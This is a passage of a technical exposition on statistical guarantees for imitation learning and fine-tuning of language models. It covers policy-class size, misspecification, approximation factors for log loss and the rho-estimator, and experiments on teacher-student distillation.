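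A network with a billion weights therefore has a $\log|\Pi|$ of up to about $2.2 \times 10^{10}$. With 100,000 demonstrations, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance is about 440,000. The squared distance is never more than 2, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 440 billion demonstrations, or about 220 billion if the weights were stored in 16 bits. With only 100,000 demonstrations, a network could have at most about 225 weights for the bound to be 0.1.

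The count is crude because many settings of the weights produce the same policy, or nearly the same one. Covering numbers avoid this double counting. In the definition that Foster and colleagues use, a set $\Pi'$ covers $\Pi$ at precision $\eta$ if every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ has a partner $\pi'$ in $\Pi'$ such that

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi'(y \mid x)} \le \eta \quad \text{for every question } x \text{ and answer } y.$$

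The covering number $\mathcal{N}(\eta)$ is the size of the smallest such set. For any precision $\eta$, maximum likelihood then satisfies

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\tilde\pi}) \le \frac{6\log(2\,\mathcal{N}(\eta)/\delta)}{m} + 4\eta.$$

A finer precision makes the second term smaller but requires more policies in the cover. For example, the class of all policies that answer 11 with some probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and 13 otherwise, is infinite, but 4,600 policies evenly spaced in log-odds cover it at a precision of 0.001. With 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.007 + 0.004, or about 0.011.

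Covering numbers still don't give a useful bound for a billion-parameter network, however. For typical classes with $d$ adjustable parameters, $\log\mathcal{N}(\eta)$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so it is still in the billions for such a network. Foster and colleagues describe why neural networks generalise as an active area of research. Since fine-tuned models often answer new questions well, the bound must be very loose for them. One possible reason is that the set of policies that matters is far smaller than the number of weights suggests.

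### Whether pretraining leaves a smaller class

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually changes its weights only slightly. Most weight settings produce gibberish, and fine-tuning will never reach them. One could therefore argue that the effective class consists of the few policies close to the pretrained model.

A small change to the proof makes this reply precise. The union bound allowed each policy an equal share, $\delta/|\Pi|$, of the total probability of failure. The shares can instead be unequal. Give each policy a weight $p(\pi)$, with the weights fixed before the examples arrive and summing to at most 1, and allow it a share of $\delta\,p(\pi)$. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and the bound becomes

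$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\tilde\pi}) \le \frac{2\log\big(1/(p(\hat\pi)\,\delta)\big)}{m}.$$

Equal weights of $1/|\Pi|$ recover the old bound. After pretraining, a developer has reason to give more weight to policies that differ little from the pretrained model. A natural choice is to give weight $2^{-b}$ to a policy whose difference from that model takes $b$ bits to describe in a code fixed in advance. If the fine-tuned model's difference takes 5,000 bits to describe, then 100,000 demonstrations give a bound of about 0.07, regardless of the network's size.

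This version still requires the demonstrator to belong to the class, and also requires the learned policy to have a short description. If the demonstrator's answers follow a complicated pattern, the policy that fits them best may need a long description.

The *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* is an informal version of the reply, with no number of bits specified. It states that models acquire their capabilities mainly in pretraining, so a small, high-quality set of examples is enough for fine-tuning. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents it as one side of an unresolved disagreement about how much data fine-tuning needs.

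Some experiments fit the assumption of a simple class. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on other models' solutions to 7,500 maths problems. The tokens whose rank among the likely next tokens shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". For the largest students they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. One of these students, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 73.0 on five maths tests after training on long solutions and 59.3 after training on short ones. Training relatively few weights can therefore make a large difference. But even ten million added weights would give a $\log|\Pi|$ of up to 220 million, so LoRA alone doesn't make the bound useful.

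Other evidence points to a larger effective class, at least for reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on data for reasoning models. In most of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science. Scores rose strongly as they increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples. If a few hundred examples were enough to pick out a good policy from a tiny effective class, scores should have levelled off much earlier.

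The same researchers also varied how many answers the teacher gave to each question. At 16 answers per question, 31,600 examples cover only about 2,000 questions. In their science data, with exact duplicate questions removed, the average score was 35.0 with one answer per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with sixteen. These differences are small, given standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so the student learned roughly as much from about 2,000 questions as from 31,600. That would be surprising if the student had to learn the teacher's way of answering separately for each question, as with the habitual demonstrator. The result is mild evidence for smallness, though test scores don't measure how close the student's distribution is to the teacher's.

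### Human writers

The plausibility of an exact or a close match depends on who or what writes the examples. In the classic case, a single human expert writes them. There is no reason to think that any setting of a transformer's weights reproduces that person's writing exactly. A close match is more plausible, since the model has already learned from large amounts of human text.

Random variation in the expert's wording adds little to the size of the class, since a single policy can describe an expert who tosses a coin between "so" and "therefore". Systematic preferences add more. Each independent habit with two options doubles the number of candidate policies and adds 0.69 to $\log|\Pi|$. A thousand such habits add 693, which raises the bound by 0.14 with 10,000 demonstrations, even if none of them affects correctness. The proof also assumes one fixed policy that answers each question independently.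 An expert who gets tired, learns, or draws on earlier answers during the work doesn't have such a policy.

If the developer assigns questions at random to $K$ paid writers, the demonstrator's policy is the average of their policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. Membership of each writer's policy in $\Pi$ doesn't imply membership of the average. The group's probability for the next token is

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \pi_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

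where $w_k$ is the probability that writer $k$ is the author, given the question and the text so far. A model that reproduces the group exactly must therefore do the equivalent of guessing the author from the opening words and continuing in that author's style.

Combining several writers also makes the class larger. If each writer comes from a class with a log-cardinality of 1,000, the class of averages over $K$ writers has a log-cardinality of up to about $1{,}000K$. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.2 for one writer and 8 for forty. A style guide can reduce the variety among writers. But if writers choose the topics they know best, the mixture changes from question to question, so the class must also include mixtures whose weights depend on the question.

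A pool of models raises the same problem. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers from six models to about 80,800 coding, maths and logic questions and filtered them for correctness. They compared training on the strongest model's answers alone with training on three times as many answers drawn at random from the pool. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.8 with the single teacher and 31.7 with the mixed set, while Mistral-7B averaged 32.7 with both. Tripling the data helped neither model, as one might expect if a mixture is harder to learn. However, more than two-fifths of Llama's drop came from one test, in which the model writes programs to solve maths problems. Its score there fell from 38.1 to 11.2, which suggests a specific failure with that format more than a general harm from mixing.

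### Writers who know more than their answers show

A writer may consult a book, or work something out on scratch paper that never appears in the answer. If $z$ stands for this hidden material, the writer's policy is

$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z).$$

The sum depends only on $x$ and $y$, so the writer still has a policy in the formal sense. But that policy can be much more complicated than the writer's reasoning.

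An expert asked for 4,817 × 6,392 might multiply the numbers on paper and write only "30,790,264". A language model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces the first digit. For long enough numbers, a network of a given size may have no setting of its weights that gets the product right. If the expert writes out the working, each token follows from the earlier ones by a small step. Including the working could therefore bring an expert into the policy class who would otherwise be outside it.

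Showing the work helps only if the learner can follow it. Li and colleagues trained students on either long solutions, in which the teacher reflects and checks its work, or short ones. All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better after training on short solutions, and all five larger students did better after training on long ones. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 34.2 with short solutions and 27.0 with long ones. The long and short solutions came from different teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

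Looked-up facts raise a different problem, because examples of some facts don't help with others. Suppose the questions ask when various little-known bridges opened, and each bridge has 100 plausible years. For $N$ bridges there are $100^N$ possible lists of dates, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about $4.6N$. The habitual demonstrator's class has the same structure, but any prime was a correct answer in that case, while each bridge has only one correct year. Assuming that correctness is simple wouldn't help either, since the rule for correctness has to include all the dates.

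If a learner hasn't already learned the dates and lacks the capacity to memorise them, it maximises likelihood by spreading its probability over the plausible years. On a new question of this kind, it will output a year, which will nearly always be wrong. This is one theoretical reason to worry that training a model on facts new to it could teach it to make things up. The argument gives no estimate of how large the effect is in practice.

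Rohatgi and colleagues describe a related problem in robotics, where the expert's choice may depend on the full history while the learner's policy depends only on the current state. The expert can then lie outside the learner's class, however many demonstrations there are.

### A teacher model with the same architecture

Language models now write many of the examples that other models learn from. Zhang and colleagues describe sampling answers from strong models as common practice, and Guha and colleagues note that many open reasoning projects rely on a single teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Developers of frontier reasoning models don't publish their complete training methods, so more is known about open models.

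The assumption that the teacher belongs to $\Pi$ is most plausible when the teacher and learner have the same architecture. The teacher is then in $\Pi$ by construction, because its weights are one of the settings the class includes. Foster and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. No comparable argument exists for a human writer.

The argument requires the developer to draw answers from the teacher's own distribution and to give the teacher the same prompt that the learner will see. Developers often adjust the *temperature*, a constant that divides the network's final scores to sharpen or flatten the token probabilities. This change does no harm in a typical transformer, because rescaling the last layer has the same effect, so the adjusted teacher is still in the class. But if the teacher always picks its most probable token, every other token has a probability of zero, which a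 network with finite weights can approach but can't match exactly. Li and colleagues' teachers picked tokens this way by default.

Hidden prompts can cause a larger mismatch. Suppose the developer gives the teacher model a page of instructions, $s$, before each question, $x$, and removes the page before training the learner. The demonstrator's policy is then $\pi_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights. There may be no setting of the weights that gives the same answers without the page. A learner can probably come close if the page only describes a tone of voice. If the page contains a reference solution to each question, the teacher's answers depend on information that the learner doesn't have.

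The most common reason for a mismatch is that developers want a teacher better than the student. A larger network can compute things that a smaller one can't, and Rohatgi and colleagues list training a weak student on a powerful teacher as one way the demonstrator can fall outside the student's policy class in language modeling. The stronger teacher may still be the better choice. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and the student falls 20 points short, the student is right 70 per cent of the time, which is better than perfectly copying a teacher that is right 60 per cent of the time.

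Using the same architecture for the teacher and learner doesn't make the policy class smaller. The class still contains every setting of the weights, so the count for a billion parameters is unchanged. If the teacher and learner also started from the same pretrained model, the teacher's difference from that model might have a short description, which could make the weighted bound small.

Li and colleagues tested how student models of different sizes learn from a larger and a smaller teacher, which were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept only solutions that passed a correctness filter. Eight of the ten students, whose names include their sizes in billions of parameters, had the following average scores on five maths tests.

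| Student | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.6 | 53.3 |

The smallest students learned more from the small teacher, and the larger students from the large one. The paper concludes that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from large teachers, although both 3B students scored slightly higher with the 72B teacher. Differences below one point mean little here because one of the five tests, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so a single question moves the average by about 0.7 points.

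Low capacity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also found that small base models (those with pretraining only) learned less well from large teachers than their instruction-tuned versions did. The two versions have the same architecture and hence the same $\Pi$, so a given teacher is in the class for both or for neither. The difference must come from the starting point, which affects how easily training finds a good fit and how far the weights have to move. Unlike the usual guarantee, the weighted bound can account for the starting point.

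Guha and colleagues found that the best-scoring teacher isn't always the best one to learn from. They trained their 7B student on answers from three teachers and averaged its scores over all eight tests.

| Teacher | Trained on code questions | Trained on maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 9, 8 and 23 points on three of the tests, yet QwQ-32B was the better teacher. This may be because QwQ-32B is a closer fit to the student, which comes from the same family of models, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect. A teacher's size isn't a good guide to fit either. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has 14 billion parameters, the fewest of the three, and was by far the worst teacher. After training on its answers to code questions, the student averaged 0.5 on the code tests, a score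 so low that a problem with the format of the answers may be to blame.

### The model's own answers, filtered for correctness

A developer can also sample answers from the model that is about to be trained, discard the incorrect ones and train on the rest. All the new information comes from this filter. Without it, the demonstrator would be the model itself, so it would belong exactly to the policy class, but there would be nothing to learn.

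Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training and $a(x)$ its accuracy on question $x$. With 0-1 rewards, the filtered demonstrator has the policy

$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, r_\star(x, y)}{a(x)}.$$

Suppose a model answers the prime question with 17 in 60 per cent of cases and 15 in the rest. Filtering for correct answers turns it into a demonstrator who always answers 17. If the filter had wrongly accepted only 15, the demonstrator would always answer 15. With $\pi_0$ fixed, each reward function produces one filtered demonstrator, so there are no more filtered demonstrators than reward functions. In this special case, a simple rule for correctness does imply a simple demonstrator.

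However, the demonstrator may no longer belong to the model's policy class. Suppose the model guesses the products of long numbers and a calculator filters out the wrong guesses. The filtered demonstrator is always right, but there may be no setting of the weights that makes the model always right on its own. The calculator's results shape the demonstrator's policy in the same way an expert's scratch work does.

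Filtering also changes the distribution of questions, because a question drops out if none of its sampled answers is correct. With four attempts per question, a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time almost always stays in the data, while one it gets right 5 per cent of the time stays only 19 per cent of the time. Hard questions are therefore rarer in training than in the test, but the guarantee assumes the same distribution for both.

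One row of the teacher comparison by Li and colleagues happens to include this kind of demonstrator. The small teacher for Qwen2.5-3B was the same model, so the student learned from its own filtered solutions. Although this teacher was the closest available fit, it gave the student no advantage. The student averaged 39.4 with it, 39.7 with the 72B teacher, and 43.4 with short solutions from a 32B model.

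To test filters on a teacher's answers, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter and sampled 31,600 of those that remained. For maths questions, training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, training on answers that a GPT model had judged correct gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. No filter in any subject clearly beat using all the answers. Keeping only answers judged correct made the demonstrator nominally more accurate but did not produce a better student, perhaps because the filter removed useful hard questions along with the wrong answers, or because the GPT judge was unreliable.

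### Choosing answers that fit the learner

Zhang and colleagues selected answers for fit directly, by taking the correct answers to each question that had the highest probability under the untrained learner. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 when trained on these answers, compared with 38.8 for the strongest teacher's answers and 31.7 for the larger random set. Mistral-7B averaged 36.3, compared with 32.7 for both alternatives. In a second experiment, they applied the method to existing fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Training on the selected answers beat training on the full collection, which was 4.5 times as large, by up to 6.1 points.

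The selected answers come from six models, and which model supplies the answer changes from question to question. This demonstrator is complicated if we count policies, but it is simple relative to the learner's starting point, because the learner needs to change less to reproduce it. The results therefore support the idea that pretraining determines what counts as simple. They don't show that closeness to the starting point alone caused the gain. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so choosing the most probable answer also tends to favour short ones, which may be easier to learn for other reasons.

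An experiment with mixed teachers also shows that the closest fit isn't always best. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on solutions drawn 20 per cent from the 72B teacher and 80 per cent from the student's own model. The student averaged 45.8, about six points more than with either source alone, even though the mixture is a more complicated demonstrator than either one.

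## When the demonstrator lies outside the class

If the demonstrator's policy is not in $\Pi$, the class is *misspecified*. This may happen because a developer chooses a class that is too small or makes too specific an assumption about the demonstrator, such as that the demonstrator chooses uniformly among the correct answers. The proof for maximum likelihood then fails at its last step. The method could still work if the class contains a policy close to the demonstrator's and maximum likelihood finds it, but sometimes it picks a much worse policy instead.

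### How one unusual answer can mislead maximum likelihood

Suppose each question has a standard answer, which the demonstrator gives 99.9 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the demonstrator gives an unusual answer that is also correct. The class contains two policies. Policy A always gives the standard answer, so it assigns the unusual one a probability of zero. Policy B picks uniformly from a million strings, of which only the standard and unusual answers are correct.

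Policy A is always right, and its squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is about 0.001. Policy B is right twice in a million attempts, and its squared distance is 1.998, close to the maximum of 2. If the examples include even one unusual answer that A never gives, A's likelihood is zero. Maximum likelihood then picks B, which gives every example a probability of one in a million. Such an answer appears with probability 0.63 in 1,000 demonstrations and is nearly certain to appear in 10,000, so more data makes the failure more likely.

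A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because its last step, the *softmax*, turns any finite scores into positive probabilities. If A gave the unusual answer a small probability $q$, its average loss would be about $0.001 \times \log(1/q)$, compared with 13.8 for B. Maximum likelihood would select B only if $q$ were below $10^{-6000}$. No realistic model gives a single token such a low probability, but a long answer can cause the same failure without any extreme token probabilities. If A gives each token a probability of 0.06, an unusual answer of 5,000 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-6000}$.

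### The approximation factor

To measure how well a method copes with misspecification, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best one in the class. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\tilde\pi}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(P_\pi, P_{\tilde\pi}) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(m),$$

where the last term shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The number $C$ is the *approximation factor*. It limits how many times worse than the best policy in the class the learned policy can be, given unlimited data. In the example above, the ratio is about 2,000, and making the unusual answer rarer would make it larger still. Without some limit on how small the probabilities can be, log loss has no finite $C$.

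The factor $C$ matters for rewards because the loss of value can be as large as the square root of the squared distance. If the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001, the loss of value is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 when $C$ is 1 and at most 0.1 when $C$ is 100.

### Errors that grow with the length of the answer

One way to exclude near-zero probabilities is to require that, for every policy in the class, the demonstrator's probability for any token is at most $W$ times the policy's. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even then, maximum likelihood, which minimizes log loss, can pick a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$ when the best policy in the class has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$. Here $H$ is the number of tokens in an answer.

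In their construction, every token is either *a* or *b*. The demonstrator answers ordinary and occasional questions with a string of *a*'s, and rare questions with a string of *b*'s. The class contains two policies:

- The first copies the demonstrator except on rare questions. There it writes each token independently and chooses *b* with probability only $1/W$, so it almost never gets the whole answer right.
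- The second copies the demonstrator except on occasional questions. There it begins with a wrong *b* one time in five.

Let rare questions have probability 0.001 and occasional ones probability $0.001 \times H \log W$. The first policy's average log loss is then $0.001 \times H \log W$. The second policy's is that number multiplied by $\log(5/4) \approx 0.22$, so maximum likelihood selects the second policy at every length. The values below are for $W = 10$, and the error rates assume that only the demonstrator's answer is correct.

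| Tokens per answer | Log loss of first policy | Log loss of second policy | Error rate of first policy | Error rate of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.1% | 18% |

When the first policy misses a rare answer, its log loss includes a penalty of $\log W$ for each of the $H$ tokens, but its reward falls by only 1, however long the answer is. Log loss therefore favours a policy that avoids rare but complete failures and makes many more small ones instead. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't change this. However, the mix of questions in the construction changes with $H$, so the construction doesn't imply that a fixed task gets harder as its answers get longer.

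Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, log loss achieves a $C$ of order $H\log W/\delta$. The proof splits the excess log loss of the best policy into one part per token. Each part is at most about $\log W$ times the squared Hellinger distance at that token. These distances can add up to about $H$ times the distance between whole answers, because a completely different answer counts once in the whole-answer distance but up to $H$ times in the sum.

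The $1/\delta$ dependence also reflects a real effect. With few demonstrations, an unlucky sample may overrepresent rare questions, and their large penalties can then determine which policy is selected.

### Two repairs to the loss

If the demonstrator is a language model, the developer can often record the probability it gave to each token as well as the token itself. Rohatgi and colleagues use these probabilities to smooth the loss, choosing the policy that maximises

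$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log\Big((1-\lambda)\,\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) + \lambda\,\tilde\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\Big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{H^2 m}.$$

Mixing in a little of the demonstrator's probability limits the penalty for any token. If each answer in the opening example is a single token and there are 10,000 demonstrations, $\lambda$ is 0.0001. Policy A's loss on an unusual answer is then 16.1 instead of infinite, and its average loss is about 0.016. Policy B's average loss is about 9.2, so minimizing the smoothed loss selects A.

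The second repair removes the factor of $1/\delta$. The developer divides the examples into several parts, trains a policy on each of the first few, and uses the remaining parts to choose one of the policies. For 95 per cent confidence, this takes about eight parts and four policies. An unlucky sample may spoil one policy but is unlikely to spoil all four. Together, the two repairs give a $C$ of order $H$, up to logarithmic factors, with no condition on $W$. The first repair can't be used when the demonstrators are human writers, because they can't report a probability for each word.

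### Why losses on single tokens can't do better

The remaining factor of $H$ comes from adding up separate losses for each token, not from the logarithm. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that does this has a $C$ of at least order $H$ in the worst case, even when given the demonstrator's exact policy. They base the proof on what they call a "consistency game".

A small game of this kind has eight equally likely questions, each answered with three tokens that are 0 or 1. The demonstrator's first token is 1 on all eight questions, its second is 1 on four of them, and its third is 1 on two of those four. The student is constrained separately at each position. Its first token must be 1 on exactly seven questions, its second on exactly three, and its third on exactly one, so it makes at least one mistake at each position. The student's best policy makes all three mistakes on one of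 the two questions where the demonstrator's tokens are all 1, and gets the other seven questions right.

A loss on the first token can't identify that question, because it is the same for all eight ways of missing one question. If the learner misses a question outside the group of four, its mistake on the second token must be on a different question. The same can happen at the third token, so the learner may get three answers wrong instead of one. With $2^H$ questions and $H$ tokens, it may get $H$ answers wrong instead of one.

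Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the misspecification in their proof is exponentially small. With 100 tokens, the best policy's error is about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred times that is still negligible. Their proof also requires a class with separate rules for each position, whereas a transformer uses the same weights throughout. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee for token-by-token losses, but gives little evidence of how much performance they sacrifice in practice. The earlier construction for log loss is more worrying because its errors can be large.

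A loss on whole answers can avoid the problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which covers imitation when the environment changes, considers deterministic policies. It measures misspecification by the probability that a policy departs from the expert at least once in a run, so a run with one mistake counts the same as a run with a hundred. Counting wrong answers this way would identify the best policy in the game above.

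### The ρ-estimator

The *ρ-estimator*, a method from the statisticians Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart, handles classes of random policies too. It compares every pair of policies on the probabilities they give to whole answers:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\, \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tau\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi'(y_i \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad \tau(r) = \frac{1-\sqrt{r}}{1+\sqrt{r}}.$$

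If $\tau(r)$ were $-\log r$, this rule would reduce to maximum likelihood. But $\tau$ lies between −1 and 1, so no single example can outweigh all the others. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 demonstrations in the opening example are unusual. Each unusual answer adds 1 to policy A's total against B, and each standard answer subtracts 0.998. The total is about −9,960, so A wins.

Rohatgi and colleagues apply the ρ-estimator to imitation learning and prove that its $C$ is a constant, 68 in their proof, that does not depend on the length of the answers. The statistical term is $192\sqrt{2}\log(4|\Pi|/\delta)/m$. For a class of a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, that term is about 0.49, while the corresponding term for maximum likelihood in a class that contains the demonstrator is 0.0034. These constants are probably loose, but unless they are tightened, the guarantee is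 useful only with a great deal of data.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. With four candidate policies, the ρ-estimator needs only a few comparisons, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it this way to choose among the policies in their second repair. With a neural network, the developer would have to search for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time. The sum also doesn't split into separate terms for each token. For long answers, the ratio of two policies' probabilities is often enormous or tiny, where $\tau$ is nearly flat, so gradient-based training would get little signal.

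If the developer had the demonstrator's probabilities, they could simplify the search by comparing each policy with the demonstrator instead of with every rival policy. Alternatively, the developer could smooth the probability of the whole answer instead of each token's. $C$ is constant for both methods, but Rohatgi and colleagues expect neither to be practical.

### The cost of computing a better policy

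An efficient algorithm of some other kind might still achieve a small $C$. Rohatgi and colleagues investigate this for *autoregressive linear models*, which resemble a language model with everything but its last layer frozen. A fixed function $\phi$ turns the question and the tokens so far into a list of $d$ numbers, and the model learns one weight for each:

$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \exp\big(\langle \theta, \phi(x, y_{\le t})\rangle\big).$$

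Maximum likelihood is easy to compute for these models, so any difficulty comes from misspecification. The proof of hardness relies on *learning parity with noise*, a problem that cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can solve. Each example is a string of bits with a label for whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the task is to predict the correct labels. Rohatgi and colleagues spread this problem across the tokens of an answer, so that an efficient learner with a small $C$ could solve it.

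If the cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep $C$ constant for all these models, or even keep its growth slightly slower than every power of $H$. The result doesn't rule out a $C$ of order $\sqrt{H}$, and it doesn't apply when the learner can see the demonstrator's token probabilities.

For models with a two-token vocabulary, Rohatgi and colleagues improve on this with an algorithm that learns answers in blocks of $K$ tokens and achieves a $C$ of order $H/K$. It runs in polynomial time if $K$ is fixed and the weights and features are bounded, but the running time grows exponentially with $K$.

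### When log loss is safe

Foster and colleagues give a condition under which ordinary maximum likelihood avoids these failures. It uses the *χ² divergence*,

$$D_{\chi^2}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z \frac{P(z)^2}{Q(z)} - 1,$$

which is large if $Q$ gives a low probability to something that $P$ does fairly often. Maximum likelihood then satisfies, up to constant factors,

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\tilde\pi}) \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m} + \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\chi^2}(P_{\tilde\pi} \,\|\, P_\pi).$$

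So log loss is safe if some policy in the class gives enough probability to everything the demonstrator writes. In the opening example, the divergence for policy A is infinite because A gives the unusual answer a probability of zero. If A gave that answer a probability of $10^{-4}$, the divergence would be 0.008, and at $10^{-6}$ it would be about 1. Maximum likelihood would still select A at any probability above $10^{-6000}$, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

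A softmax model always has a finite divergence from a demonstrator who writes answers of limited length, but that divergence can be large. If each token's ratio is at most $W$, the ratio for an answer of $H$ tokens can be as large as $W^H$. Suppose a teacher model always writes its most probable token, and the student gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.99. The student then gives a five-token answer a probability of 0.95, and the χ² divergence is 0.05. For a 500-token answer, the probability is 0.0066 and the divergence is about 151. The condition is therefore plausible for short answers, but for long ones it requires an extremely close match at almost every token.

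In the 500-token case, the squared Hellinger distance is 1.84, so even a method with $C = 1$ would have no useful guarantee if this student were the best in its class. Yet the student would reproduce the teacher's answer exactly if it also wrote its most probable token each time. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this kind of misspecification is meaningful for language model pretraining, where the best policy in the class may be far from the source of the text.

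### Whether the growth comes from the choice of distance

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that $C$ grows with length only because the analysis uses Hellinger distance. They instead measure both misspecification and the learner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole answers, which is what log loss minimises given unlimited data. This divergence is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so their analysis avoids the step that introduced a factor of $H$. If $\log W$ is bounded, maximum likelihood then has an approximation factor that doesn't depend on length. The statistical term still does, and is of order $H\log|\Pi|/m$ for a model that uses the same rule at every position. They prove that no method can avoid this dependence on $H$, but the term shrinks with more data.

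The two results are consistent. In the construction with *a*'s and *b*'s, the second policy is closer to the demonstrator in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and log loss selects it. But at 400 tokens the second policy is wrong 18 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the first. Changing the measure explains this choice but doesn't make the second policy more accurate. Kullback–Leibler divergence also doesn't help in the opening example, where it is infinite for policy A.

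### Demonstrations the learner can't use

Misspecification can cause trouble even when every answer is a single action. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, describe a demonstrator who usually gives a correct answer that the student can't produce. The student can choose between two other answers to each question, of which one is correct. The demonstrator gives that one only once in every $k$ demonstrations. The class contains a perfect policy and the demonstrator is always right, but any method that learns only from the demonstrations can lose value of order

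$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{k\log|\Pi|}{m}\right\}.$$

If $k$ is 1,000, the learner needs about 1,000 times as many demonstrations as it would if the demonstrator always gave the answer it could use. The ρ-estimator can't avoid this, because the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 1.94 from the demonstrator, which makes a guarantee based on distance empty. In practice, this might happen when a teacher solves problems by a method too advanced for the student and only occasionally writes out a simpler one.

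In experiments on arithmetic puzzles and maths problems, the same researchers used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into a stronger teacher, then fine-tuned the base model on the teacher's answers. The student matched this teacher, which was in the student's policy class because both came from the same base model. When the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that scores over 95 per cent on the GSM8K test of school maths, the student fell well short of it. This fits the theory, but the first teacher was also closer to the student's starting point, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of class membership from the effect of how far the student had to move.

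On-policy distillation can get around the shortage of usable demonstrations, because the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's own answers. Zhang, Gai and colleagues prove that this feedback can lead to good answers if the policies that the teacher rates highly, among those the student can represent, also earn high reward. A strong teacher may fail this condition. One student averaged 25.0 per cent on two years of the AIME maths competition. Distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised its score to 32.8 per cent, but distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it to only 27.1 per cent.

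A student can also answer differently from its teacher and still be nearly as accurate. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared 840 responses to AIME problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528 with 840 from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its answers. Response lengths alone showed a total variation distance of at least 30 per cent, and the rates at which the word "wait" appeared differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. A bound based on total variation must hold even for a reward function that depends on length or on the word "wait". Rohatgi and colleagues accept that such bounds may be too pessimistic if the reward function belongs to a class with known structure.

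## Assuming that correctness is simple instead

Under the *reward class assumption* of Joshi and colleagues, the true reward function $r_\star$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$, and $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is small relative to the number of demonstrations. The demonstrator may follow any policy.

Suppose a developer has examples of people naming numbers between 10 and 20, but isn't sure whether a correct answer is any prime, any odd number or any whole number in that range. The class $\mathcal{R}$ then has three members, and $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is 1.1 whether the constant, the random or the habitual demonstrator wrote the examples. The learner has to do nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true rule, without ever finding out which rule that is. Here it can answer 11, which is correct under all three.

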